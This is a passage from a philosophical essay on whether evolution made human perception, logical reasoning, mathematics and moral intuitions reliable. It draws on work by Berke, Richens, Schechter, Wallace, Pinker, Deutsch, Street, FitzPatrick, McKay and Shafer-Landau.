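Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, reran those simulations with one change. In the original version, a resource came in 11 quantities, whose payoffs might be 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The simulated creatures could see only two colors, and each inherited a rule for which quantities looked red and which looked green. The researchers counted a rule as veridical, or true to the world, if it divided the scale at one point, with red on one side and green on the other. With a single set of payoffs, such rules nearly died out. The winners typically saw the middle quantities in one color and both ends in the other, so they could distinguish good quantities from bad ones but not too little from too much.

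Berke and colleagues give the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. It can safely see very fresh and very salty pools as the same color. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, it will go hungry unless it can tell the two kinds of pool apart.

Suppose the payoffs above are for laying eggs in pools of increasing saltiness. A frog that sees pools 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red can expect 17.6 from a green pool and 4 from a red one. A second frog, which sees pools 1 to 5 as red and the rest as green, can expect only 11 from a green pool and 9.2 from a red one. Now suppose the frogs also eat larvae, which are worth 20 in the freshest pool and 2 less in each saltier one. For the first frog, red and green pools are both worth 10 on average, so its eyesight doesn't help it find food. The second can expect 16 from a red pool and 5 from a green one.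 If both frogs can always choose between a red and a green pool, the first gets 27.6 from one laying and one meal, and the second gets 27. With two meals for each laying, the first gets 37.6 and the second gets 43.

In the simulations, creatures always knew which task they faced and could prefer red for one and green for another, but they could not change how they saw things. Berke and colleagues think human vision is like this, because people still see the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal after measuring them. They acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether goals can change what people see.

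Each run began with 1,000 creatures that had random rules and lasted 1,500 generations. In each generation, the creatures made 100 choices and had offspring in proportion to their total payoff. Offspring copied their parent's rule with occasional mutations. There were 1,000 runs for each of nine numbers of tasks. With one task, a veridical rule was the most common at the end of 8 percent of runs. That share rose to 12 percent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000.

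The first simulations needed hundreds of tasks only because the researchers chose them at random, and many were similar. In a second set, they used two tasks and varied how much the payoffs overlapped. About 10 percent of runs ended with a veridical rule when the overlap was almost complete, 91 percent when it was about half, and all of them when it was about a tenth. Only about 1 percent of possible rules were veridical, so runs would rarely have ended with one by chance.

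Perception counts as "veridical" here even if a creature sees everything as red or green and so knows only whether there is a lot or a little of something. The results also depend on creatures having more kinds of task than qualities they can perceive. If a frog could perceive a separate quality for each task, each perception could be useful without being accurate. Berke and colleagues suggest that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as dung beetles. People might use the same branch as firewood, a weapon, a walking stick or a splint, so selection is more likely to have given them accurate perceptions of its length and strength.

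### Plans with several steps

People also have to predict what will happen if they use the branch. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve many multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on a goal and what has happened so far. The proof assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that each action in a given state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states, that any state can be reached from any other, and that the agent can always see which state it is in.

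The goals are sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between sequences. In one example, the agent can repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer to do it. An agent that chooses well has to favor the option more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals which one that is. From enough such choices, an observer can work out the probabilities, just as the creature's choices under different stakes narrowed down what it could believe about a predator.

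Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If an action leads to some result with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 80 percent as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 25 percentage points for goals of up to 11 steps, 8 points for 101 steps, and 2.5 points for 1,001 steps. Agents that plan further ahead therefore need a better model. An agent that only has to achieve things with its next action doesn't need a model, because Richens and colleagues prove that these probabilities can't be inferred from its choices, even if they are perfect.

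The proof assumes that the agent is competent at every goal it requires, which is probably unrealistic for animals. To test what happens when this assumption fails, the researchers trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still estimate the probabilities from the agents' choices with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and requires competence at a smaller range of goals.

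Richens and colleagues suggest that animals would have needed an accurate model of their surroundings if they had to solve simple either-or problems about where to go and could die if they failed the first time. Such a model could then support other abilities, without special pressure from complicated social life. The theorem doesn't show that our ancestors were competent enough for it to apply, but people who made tools, stored food and planned journeys probably came closer than most animals.

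The theorem also leaves room for mistakes about uncommon events. If an event has a probability of 5 percent, the error bound for goals of up to 11 steps is about 11 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that behaves as if the event never happened. An accurate model also doesn't have to consist of true beliefs. For example, a sailor can navigate well by the stars while believing that they circle the earth. Richens and colleagues locate the model in the agent's choices and make no claim about what the agent knows.

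### Reliability in logic

Planning also requires people to combine what they know. Schechter asks how people came to be reliable about logic, given that logical truths don't depend on human thought and people don't perceive them the way they perceive a tree. He answers that people usually recognize logical truths by reasoning with reliable rules, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B." He then has to explain why selection would have favored such rules.

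It isn't obvious that natural selection would favor reliable deductive reasoning, because a valid conclusion contains no information that wasn't already in the premises. Schechter replies that people often can't use the information until they draw the conclusion. Someone who believes that a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it isn't in the left one, has no immediate reason to avoid the right one until they infer that the predator is there. Logical concepts such as "or" are useful in a similar way. A thirsty person who believes that a glass contains either water or vodka should take a sip to find out, whereas they would drink it if they were sure it was water and look elsewhere if they were sure it was vodka.

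Stich's objection applies here too, since a quick rule that often leads to minor mistakes might be more useful than a slow, reliable one. Schechter accepts this for some kinds of thinking but doubts it for deduction. People use the same rules to reason about predators, water and their neighbors, so no one type of mistake is always less harmful. The rules are also simple, and adding exceptions would make them harder to store and use. Deduction is slow, but speed matters less in long-term planning, where people have time to think and a mistake can do great harm. Schechter therefore suggests that our ancestors needed highly reliable rules for planning.

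He claims only that this explanation is plausible, and he leaves open whether culture did more than genes to spread the rules. Experiments give some reason for caution about how reliably people reason. Stich describes a test by Peter Wason, Philip Johnson-Laird and their colleagues, who showed people four cards, each with one half hidden. They asked which hidden halves people would need to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the hidden halves of the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right. Only five of the 128 university students in one group got this right.

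People did far better with a more realistic version about envelopes. When they had to check the rule that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 were right. In another experiment, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read a description of a man and judged him more likely to be a Republican lawyer than a lawyer, although every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

Schechter thinks that such mistakes mostly come from misapplying good rules. The envelope result fits this explanation. But some people in the card experiment persisted in their mistake after the researchers showed them a card that broke the rule. They agreed that it did, yet insisted that they had never needed to see it, which is hard to dismiss as a slip. Schechter's claim is about what people believe after reflection and discussion, so the later judgments of people in the experiment matter more than their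 first ones. Selection may have made people good at deduction with familiar material without making them quick to recognize the same logical form elsewhere.

### Where selection supports reliability

Premise 3 is too strong if it means that selection made every human standard better than chance. If 5 percent of rustles come from predators, a creature that believes every rustle is a predator will be wrong 95 percent of the time, while a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. Selection can still favor this belief, because missing a predator is more dangerous than fleeing from nothing. If a whole species inherited the belief, its members would agree about every rustle and usually be wrong. Selection can therefore produce the kind of shared bias that premise 2 has to exclude.

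People can sometimes correct such a bias once they understand it. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, fear will probably exaggerate how common the danger is. Someone who knows this can still get out of the way, but give their fear less weight when estimating how likely the danger is. They can also count how many rustles come from predators.

Natural selection gives us more reason to trust beliefs that people used in many decisions where mistakes had different consequences, especially beliefs about common events and observable objects. A mistake that helped in one decision would often have done harm in another. We have similar reason to trust deduction because people used the same rules to plan for many purposes, although they still apply them badly to unfamiliar problems. Selection gives less reason to trust a belief that served only one purpose, or one about events too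 rare to affect many lives.

If the truth about a question never affected whether people survived or had children, natural selection could not have directly favored answering it correctly. People might still answer it well using abilities they acquired for other reasons, as mathematicians do, but premise 3 alone gives no reason to expect this. Whether the truth about moral questions affected survival or reproduction is a separate dispute.

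## Why general reasoning can do more than it was selected for

According to premise 4 of the argument for hope, reasoning that is general enough to be useful in daily life also works on questions that never affected anyone's survival. Mathematics is the usual example. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought natural selection could not explain why people are capable of mathematics.

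### Wallace's puzzle

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), the British naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace agreed with Darwin that selection makes a creature only as good as the struggle for existence requires, and can't prepare it for future needs. Wallace then compared brain sizes. On a scale where an ape's brain was 10, he put the peoples he called savages at 26 and "civilized man" at 32. He took size as a rough measure of mental power. He thought foragers needed hardly more mental power than wolves or foxes, so they seemed to have much better brains than they could use.

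The ideas of number and form behind arithmetic and geometry puzzled him most. He wrote that they "could have been of no possible use to man in his early stages." Yet he thought every population had such abilities in latent form, since they occasionally appeared in individuals everywhere. He found conscience equally hard to explain.

Wallace concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human evolution for a purpose, much as breeders had produced the London dray-horse. He admitted that needing a distinct intelligence to intervene was a disadvantage of his theory, and he allowed that some deeper law of nature might be responsible instead. But he insisted that the difficulty would remain even if his solution was wrong.

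Wallace had first published the idea in a review in 1869. On 27 March that year, Darwin wrote to him that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child", meaning natural selection. After reading the review, Darwin wrote again on 14 April. He praised most of it but said he would have thought someone else had added the remarks on man. "I differ grievously from you," he wrote, and he saw no need for an additional cause. He said the subject was too long for a letter, so he did not explain how selection could have produced a mathematician.

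### Abilities that come with other abilities

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright suggested in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870) that everything people can do with their brains beyond their needs may be "only incidental to the powers which are directly serviceable." He thought Wallace had overlooked the most important of these powers, language. Even the simplest language requires people to invent signs and to turn their attention from an idea back to the sign that suggested it. Wright suspected that this might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else. Abstract reasoning would then be an extension of the same ability, and a philosopher would differ from a forager mainly in education and practice.

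In modern terms, Wright was describing a by-product, an ability that exists because selection favored something else. He borrowed an example from Wallace himself. Some birds that sing only a few simple songs in the wild learn the songs of other species in captivity and become much better singers. Nobody would conclude from this that a higher power had prepared them for captivity. *Man and Natural Selection*, a review of Wallace's argument, similarly notes that animals people tame and teach have more brain power than they habitually use.

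In 1982, the paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced a related term, exaptation, for a trait that now has a use that selection did not originally shape it for. Feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm, or helped them attract mates, before any of their descendants used them to fly. A by-product becomes an exaptation if it acquires a use that helps its owners survive or reproduce, but it may never acquire one. A proof about prime numbers, for example, can be correct even if it never helps anyone survive or reproduce.

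Wallace's principle therefore needs a qualification. Selection doesn't build an ability for a future use, but it can leave in place other things that a useful ability can do, as long as they do little harm to survival or reproduction. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so if the by-product explanation is right, our ancestors must have had plenty of use for the brain itself.

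### Pinker's answer

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) argues in *The cognitive niche* that they did, building on a proposal by John Tooby and Irven DeVore about how people get food. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off uneaten. Prey evolve speed or armor, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways around these defenses over many generations. People can think of a way around them in an afternoon, such as trapping a fast animal or soaking the poison out of a root, and the prey and plants can respond only at the pace of evolution. Tooby and DeVore called this way of life the cognitive niche.

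Wallace badly underestimated how much reasoning foraging takes. Pinker quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's description of Yanomamö hunters pursuing an armadillo. They identified an occupied burrow by the insects that gather only at active entrances, and burned material from an old termite nest there because it gives off thick smoke. Smoke rising elsewhere revealed the other exits, which they sealed. After they had dug several holes without success, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it as far down the burrow as it would go, and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. In a step close to geometry, he then laid the vine along the ground above the burrow to mark the distance he had measured underground. The others dug where they had heard the noise, and their first hole there reached the armadillo.

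Language made such knowledge more valuable because people could share it without losing it. Teaching someone to fish takes a little time, but unlike giving them a fish, it doesn't leave the teacher with less. Pinker thinks this made it easier for unrelated people to cooperate, and that reasoning, language and cooperation each increased the benefits of the other two. Language also let people combine familiar parts in new ways. A speaker with about ten choices for each word in a 20-word sentence can form about 10²⁰ different sentences.

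This explains why people would be good at hunting and bargaining, but Wallace could still ask why they can do algebra. Pinker answers that people reuse their ways of thinking about space and force for other subjects, an ability he calls metaphorical abstraction. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to Fred, and that a light went from green to red. Only the first involves a journey, but the metaphor is useful because some of the reasoning about journeys also applies to the other changes. A messenger who went to Istanbul is there now and was not before, just as Fred owns the inheritance now and did not before.

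The same holds for force. If Rose forced the door open, it would otherwise have stayed shut, and if she forced Sadie to leave, Sadie would otherwise have stayed. Pinker points out that a variable changes value much as an object changes position, and that science consists largely of finding out what makes variables change.

Pinker cites evidence that these expressions aren't just dead metaphors that people learn by heart. Children invent their own, such as one who asked for some reading "behind the dinner." He also reports experiments in which a task about space interfered with people's thinking about time and possession. This is reasonable evidence that people connect these subjects in thought, but it doesn't show that the connection usually leads them to the truth, since they can also carry over inferences that fail. For example, a person who gives a friend a fish no longer has it, but it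 would be wrong to infer the same about giving a friend a secret.

Why Evolution Is True's *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010) summarizes Pinker's view as the claim that science and mathematics are by-products, and says this may well be right. Pinker himself sees no need to give exaptation a primary role in explaining the human mind. The two descriptions are consistent if we distinguish the ability from its uses. On Pinker's account, selection favored the ability to apply old ways of thinking to new subjects, because our ancestors kept meeting new plants, animals and people. Only the use of that ability for subjects like algebra is a by-product.

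Pinker adds that people don't take to abstract reasoning easily. In most times and places, they have counted "one, two, many" and estimated larger quantities. Their untaught ideas about motion resemble a medieval theory rather than Newton's. A few people invented modern mathematics and science, and everyone else can learn them, usually with years of schooling. So we shouldn't conclude from premise 4 that people will answer unfamiliar questions well just by thinking about them.

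### Why a general rule can be simpler than a limited one

Pinker describes how people extend their reasoning to problems it wasn't selected for. It also seems that selection could hardly have given them useful reasoning that didn't extend at least partly to such problems, because a rule that works only where it helps survival or reproduction can be more complicated than a rule that works everywhere.

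Suppose our ancestors benefited from adding numbers up to 20 and never needed to add larger ones. They could have memorized all 400 sums of two numbers from 1 to 20. Or they could have written numbers in columns, learned the 100 sums of two digits from 0 to 9, and learned to carry. The second method requires less memorization, and it gives the right answer even for numbers with a thousand digits. To limit it to small numbers, they would have to add an instruction to stop whenever a number exceeds 20, which would make the method longer and gain them nothing.

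Deduction works similarly. If people know that a predator is in the left or right grove and rule out the left, they can infer that it is in the right. This inference depends only on the form of what they know. Restricting it to predators would require exceptions, which Schechter noted make a rule harder to store and use. Mathematicians use the same inference when they rule out one of two possibilities and conclude that the other holds.

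One can make the comparison precise by using each task's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program for it. Whether human values have low Kolmogorov complexity is a separate question. Natural selection modifies whatever a species already has and keeps a change if it helps at the time, whether or not the result is a shorter program. A species with ten habits for ten situations may more easily evolve an eleventh than replace them all with one rule, even if the rule would be shorter. A short rule can also take longer to apply, which matters when a predator may be nearby.

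The new answers may also be wrong. According to the medieval theory of impetus, which Pinker thinks resembles people's untaught physics, a thrown stone carries a force that gradually runs out. This simple theory works well enough for throwing stones at animals, but applied to planets, it leads people to expect that the planets will stop unless something keeps pushing them. So a general rule will usually give people an answer to a new question, but the answer is reliable only if whatever made the rule work in the old cases is also present in the new one. Carrying digits remains reliable in longer sums because the reason for carrying a ten applies equally in every column.

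### The case for specialized mechanisms

Many evolutionary psychologists doubt that selection would have produced a single general reasoner at all. Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby (2019), in *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, argue that no general-purpose system could have handled our ancestors' social lives. Suppose someone had only one goal, to have as many surviving descendants as possible, and a general ability to work out how to achieve it. They would have to calculate how sharing a meal today would affect the number of their grandchildren, which they could not do. The behavior that worked also differed from one kind of relationship to another:

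- Sharing food widely benefits everyone involved if success in hunting depends mostly on luck, but not if it depends mostly on effort.
- Friends must return favors to keep receiving them, while close relatives need not.
- Groups fall apart if nobody punishes free riders, but two people can cooperate without punishment if each can find another partner.

A system that drew the right conclusions about friends would therefore draw the wrong ones about kin. Cosmides and colleagues expect selection to have produced a separate system for each kind of relationship, and ways of detecting which kind a person is in. Even *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, which rejects the term "modules" for such systems, calls content-neutral designs inadequate for problems like finding food or a mate.

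Some experiments support this. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, used the kind of card problem that most of Wason and Johnson-Laird's students failed. People do much better on it when the rule is a social contract and they have to look for someone who broke it. In this version, performance did not depend on age or general cognitive capacity, and doing a second task at the same time did not make it worse. We would expect these results if people had a separate mechanism for catching cheats, though long practice can also make a skill automatic.

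Other clever animals' reasoning doesn't always extend to new kinds of problems either. New Caledonian crows use tools skillfully, and researchers credit them with sophisticated causal reasoning. Yet *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition* reports that the crows did not understand that another crow could serve as a means to an end, as a tool does, and did not track whether they and their partner received equal rewards. Their reasoning about objects evidently did not extend to partners, so the simplicity of a general rule was not enough to give them one that covered both.

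A weaker form of premise 4 is consistent with this evidence. Cosmides and colleagues argue that the mind has specialized parts, and the premise allows for that. Pinker also thinks that people evolved separate ways of understanding objects, places, living things and other minds, and Tooby helped to originate both proposals. On this view, people can reason about so many things because they can combine specialized parts and apply them to new material.

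The argument from different relationships is also stronger for motives than for logic. Whether one should share food may depend on whether the other person is a brother or a rival, but that relationship doesn't affect whether the predator is in the right-hand grove or the inference that it is there. This matters for premise 5 because Cosmides and colleagues attribute moral intuitions to the specialized systems and doubt that any single principle could fit all those intuitions.

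### Following any instructions

If people can combine simple steps in any order, there may be no fixed limit to what they can work out. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of instructions. A typical instruction is "in state A, if the square contains a 1, erase it, move one square left and go to state B." Different tables give machines for different tasks, such as adding or sorting. Turing proved that one machine can do the work of any other by reading that machine's table from its own tape and following the instructions.

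A machine that can do this is universal. With enough time and tape, it can carry out any computation that any such machine can, which most mathematicians believe includes everything one can compute by a step-by-step procedure. A person needs only a pencil and unlimited paper to imitate it, looking up each instruction and following it. People who soak a poisonous root, taste it, and repeat the process until the bitterness is gone already follow instructions with conditions and repetitions. If they can also keep written records, they can in principle compute anything that the most powerful computer can.

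David Deutsch, a British physicist, extended this idea from computation to explanation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any other being can. He argues that if another being's thinking is a kind of computation, people could carry out the same computation, using machines to make up for their limited memory and speed. If he is right, there is no sharp boundary between the questions that selection rewarded people for answering and the rest.

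Carrying out a computation does not guarantee understanding. A clerk could work through every step of a proof by following instructions about symbols, without knowing what the proof was about. Deutsch would say that understanding is also a computation, and that the clerk could learn to perform it too. But the clerk would first have to find that computation, and universality provides no method for doing so. Turing also proved that for some classes of precisely stated questions, no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer every time.

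Even when a procedure exists, it may be too slow. Someone who could find the most coherent set of views on 100 yes-or-no questions only by checking every combination of answers would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check. At a billion a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. The philosopher who used reflective equilibrium to assess a precautionary principle had to keep track of more than 100 elements, so anyone who reflects on a real moral question has to rely on shortcuts, and even a universal reasoner can have bad ones.

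Mistakes also accumulate. A person who gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. And a universal machine can work from any premises, including false ones. Yudkowsky's beings with the backward rule could be universal too, and they would calculate the rule's consequences correctly but still expect the wrong things.

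### From counting to proof

Mathematicians have the same problems with speed, mistakes and premises, but they have answered many questions that our ancestors never needed to ask. Pinker says children first get beyond "one, two, many" by noticing an analogy between growing quantities, positions along a line, and the order of the number words they have learned to recite. Once they see that every number has another after it, they can think about numbers larger than any collection they will ever count.

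Notation allowed people to use this idea without holding it all in their heads. To multiply 47 by 36 with modern numerals, a person needs only the products of single digits and a rule about columns. Each step is small enough to check, and the written digits preserve the results of earlier steps. The Roman numerals XLVII and XXXVI stand for the same numbers, but their symbols don't line up in columns, so they help much less with the calculation.

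Larger numbers raise new questions, such as whether the prime numbers ever run out. The Greek mathematician Euclid proved over two thousand years ago that they don't. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number greater than 1 has at least one prime factor, so some prime is not on the list. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither of these primes is on the original list. Someone who can divide and follow a deduction can check every step, even though the conclusion is about infinitely many numbers.

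Ordinary learning from experience would be much less reliable in mathematics. A forager who had safely eaten a fruit 40 times would have good reason to trust it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for all 40 whole numbers from 0 to 39, but when n is 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Mathematicians ask for a proof because a pattern that holds in every case they have tried may fail in the next one.

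They also check one another's proofs. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Others accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed that one of its steps could fail. Kempe's conclusion turned out to be true, but nobody had a correct proof of it until 1976. Such checking can make long arguments much more reliable. If it catches nine out of ten mistakes in the argument with 100 steps, the chance that none remains rises from 37 to about 90 percent.

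Pinker thinks people have to learn this kind of criticism too, because deference and polite agreement come more naturally. The head of a university department can demand a larger office, but can't demand that colleagues accept a theory. Scholars therefore have to set aside their usual deference to people of high rank and share ideas as a family shares food.

Mathematics is good evidence for premise 4, but that evidence comes from people who have notation, schooling and critics, and who work on a subject where they can break an argument into steps and test each one. Human brains were probably much the same for tens of thousands of years before anyone proved a theorem about primes.

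These checks are better at catching errors in the steps of an argument than in its premises. The German logician Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic partly on a seemingly obvious assumption, roughly that for any property there is a collection of exactly the things that have it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked him about the collection of all collections that don't contain themselves. If it contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. This contradiction forced Frege to admit that a premise he had found compelling was false.

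Other premises can be either accepted or rejected without contradiction. Euclid assumed that through a point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to that line, and for centuries mathematicians tried to prove this from his other assumptions. In the nineteenth century they found that assuming many parallels instead gives a different geometry, which is consistent if Euclid's is. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less in the new one. Two people who started from these different assumptions could reason without mistakes and never agree about triangles, and proof alone could not tell them which geometry describes physical space.

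## Whether that reach extends to moral truth

Nobody can test a moral premise by measurement, as physicists can measure space to find out which geometry describes it. According to premise 5 of the argument for hope, general reasoning can answer moral questions. Whether this is right depends on where people get their moral premises and whether that source is connected to moral truth.

### Street's dilemma

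The best-known argument against premise 5 comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues that moral realists cannot explain how natural selection relates to the truths they believe in. Her argument covers all evaluative judgments, meaning judgments about what is good, right or worth doing:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's evaluative judgments.
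2. If some evaluative truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, then selection either has some relation to those truths or has none.
3. If it has none, most evaluative judgments are probably false.
4. If it has one, selection must have favored ancestors who could recognize these truths, and there is a better scientific explanation of our judgments than that.
5. Both options are unacceptable, so people should give up realism.

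In support of step 1, Street points out that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have a reason to help those who have helped them. People could think the reverse, but creatures that neglected their young and attacked their benefactors would have left few descendants. She thinks selection shaped older inclinations that need no language, like those of a chimpanzee that favors others who have groomed it, and that these inclinations then influenced the judgments people learned to make. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a principle such as "help those who help you." If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would probably be different. Street admits that this account is speculative and presents her conclusion as conditional on it.

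To explain step 3, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. In the moral case, the chance of being right depends on how many possible answers a question has. If selection settled people's answers without regard to the truth, they would have an even chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and one chance in ten of being right about which of ten things matters most. Street expects most judgments to be false because the number of possible evaluative judgments is huge. But an even chance would already be too low for premise 2, which requires starting judgments that are better than chance.

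A realist might reply that reflection lets people correct the values that selection gave them. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed human values, but argues that selection has contaminated the tools of reflection too. The undercutting defeaters in Huemer's reply help people find suspect intuitions, but people still need some trustworthy ones to replace them.

Realists may prefer the option in step 4. Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection might have favored humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favored giraffes for their long necks. Street replies that evolution can explain the same judgments without assuming they are true. The reflex to pull one's hand away from a hot surface is useful because it links a situation to a response that protects the body. Similarly, the judgment that one should return favors leads people to return them, and people who do so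 tend to receive more help. The judgment would have this effect whether or not it was true.

This explanation is simpler than Parfit's because it doesn't require independent moral truths. Street also finds it clearer. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but realists have not explained how failing to notice an independent moral truth would harm it. Her explanation also covers judgments that many people now reject. For example, humans tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, perhaps because this directed help toward relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks outsiders deserve equal treatment can't explain this tendency by saying that our ancestors perceived a moral truth.

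Some realists think that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what makes people healthy or happy, and our ancestors could certainly have benefited from noticing those. But noticing what makes people happy is different from knowing that happiness is good. Street points out that people have to rely on their existing moral judgments to decide which natural facts are moral facts, so the same question about selection applies to those judgments.

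### Moral insight as a by-product

Premises 4 and 5 suggest a way out of the dilemma. Selection may have favored general reasoning for its practical uses, and that reasoning may also reveal moral truths. Street considers a proposal of this kind, in which moral insight is a by-product of an unspecified ability she calls C. She asks whether the evolution of C had anything to do with moral truth.

If C had nothing to do with grasping moral truth, she thinks it would be an incredible coincidence for C to give rise to an ability to do so, since that ability would presumably be sophisticated and specialized. It would be like the human eye arising as a by-product of selection for something unrelated to sight. If C did have something to do with grasping moral truth, it must already have included some basic ability to do so, and the realist still has to explain how our ancestors acquired that ability.

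The comparison with the eye is less convincing if C is general reasoning. People have no special organ for prime numbers, yet they proved that there are infinitely many by combining counting, division and deduction. Realists could likewise deny that ethics requires a specialized faculty. But Street could reply with her own example of a genuine by-product, astrophysics, which she regards as a refinement of more basic abilities to discover and model the physical world. Those abilities gave astronomers something accurate to start from. Deduction alone can't provide such a starting point in ethics because, apart from trivial cases, people can't derive a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral claims. So a realist who relies on general reasoning also needs to explain where reliable moral premises come from.

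### Garbage in, garbage out

The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks debunkers exaggerate how much of our moral thinking evolution explains. In his view, people can train themselves through reflection and teaching to follow standards that belong to moral inquiry itself, much as mathematicians follow the standards of mathematics. If asked why we condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls, we will answer that it is cruel and unjust and arbitrarily deprives them of important human goods. FitzPatrick thinks we believe it is wrong because we have recognized that these features make it wrong. If so, moral facts help explain our belief.

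McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, agrees that reflection influences what people believe. But to recognize cruelty as a reason against an action, a person must already have some idea of what counts as a moral reason. Even if that idea came from earlier reflection, their first reflection must have relied on something they already had, namely their moral concepts and their inclination to apply them to some actions and not others. If selection shaped these without regard to moral truth, reflection does not escape selection's influence.

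McKay compares this to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. Thinking hard about the data will not make it accurate. The scientist may be able to correct it with knowledge from other experiments, but people have no source of moral knowledge other than their moral intuitions.

FitzPatrick suggests that people learn about moral features through experience, including emotional experience. McKay answers that evolution shaped emotions as much as anything else. FitzPatrick could reply that people can educate their emotions, but choosing the right education requires another moral judgment. People can also correct their early intuitions once they have a better moral theory, as they correct their untaught ideas about physics. McKay accepts that this can move them some distance from their evolved starting points. But the theory also depends on those starting points, and if they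 are badly wrong, the correction may not go far enough.

FitzPatrick objects that the argument begs the question by assuming that our moral beliefs are mostly garbage, which is the point in dispute. McKay replies that he assumes only that the inputs to reflection are probably misleading. FitzPatrick's view is about the beliefs people hold after reflecting, and McKay presents the unreliability of those beliefs as a conclusion.

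This answers the charge as FitzPatrick made it, but the evidence still doesn't fully support the comparison with the scientist. The scientist has discovered that his data is inaccurate, while someone who learns that selection shaped their moral intuitions has discovered only that they might well have had those intuitions even if the intuitions were false. Some could still be true, and Huemer thought that if a third of them were, people could find the true ones by looking for those that fit together.

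McKay's argument doesn't depend on the intuitions being false, however. He compares a realist who learns about evolution to someone who learns that they are red-green color-blind. A wall may be green, but they can no longer conclude this from how it looks, and looking again doesn't help. Similarly, finding an intuition compelling is no longer a good reason to count it among Huemer's true third.

### Beliefs with no survival value

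Realists could avoid this problem if some moral beliefs had a different origin. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, points out that debunkers usually conclude that a belief evolved if it would have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. By the same test, beliefs that would not have helped them probably came from somewhere else. His examples include concern for distant peoples and future generations, kindness to small animals, and speaking truth to power. People could use these beliefs to assess their other moral beliefs. He thinks Huemer's formal intuitions have too little content for this, because they don't specify which things are better.

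Shafer-Landau acknowledges that selection may have produced these beliefs indirectly, which would weaken his proposal. Concern for distant strangers could come from sympathy, which might have evolved because it was useful among people who lived together. He replies that debunkers would have to show this for every such belief, and they are far from having done so. If they insist that every moral belief must have originated this way, their theory becomes hard to test. But he concedes that this leaves realists dependent on future research. Nobody can yet say with confidence which moral beliefs selection shaped, and a debunker could use this uncertainty as a reason to suspend judgment about all of them.

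McKay objects that a belief which selection did not shape is even less likely to be true. In his account, accurate abilities first appear through random variation and then become common because they help their owners survive. He therefore offers realists a dilemma:

- If natural or cultural selection heavily shaped our moral intuitions, they probably don't track the truth, because selection favored them for their effects.
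- If it did not shape them, they probably don't track the truth either, because no other known process makes accurate abilities common in a species.

Schechter's dice help explain the second part. Only about one set of five dice in 7,776 will show all sixes if nobody throws away the others.

McKay argues that even if people learned their moral beliefs from their culture, those beliefs were still selected, because cultures spread the ones that gain followers. People who think contraception is wrong tend to have more children, who may learn the belief from them, and groups that feel a duty to impose their way of life may absorb or destroy groups that don't. Even admirable beliefs, such as the view that everyone should have access to education, may have spread because they made societies richer. If our ancestors chose their moral rules by careful thought, they too had to start from evolved inclinations.

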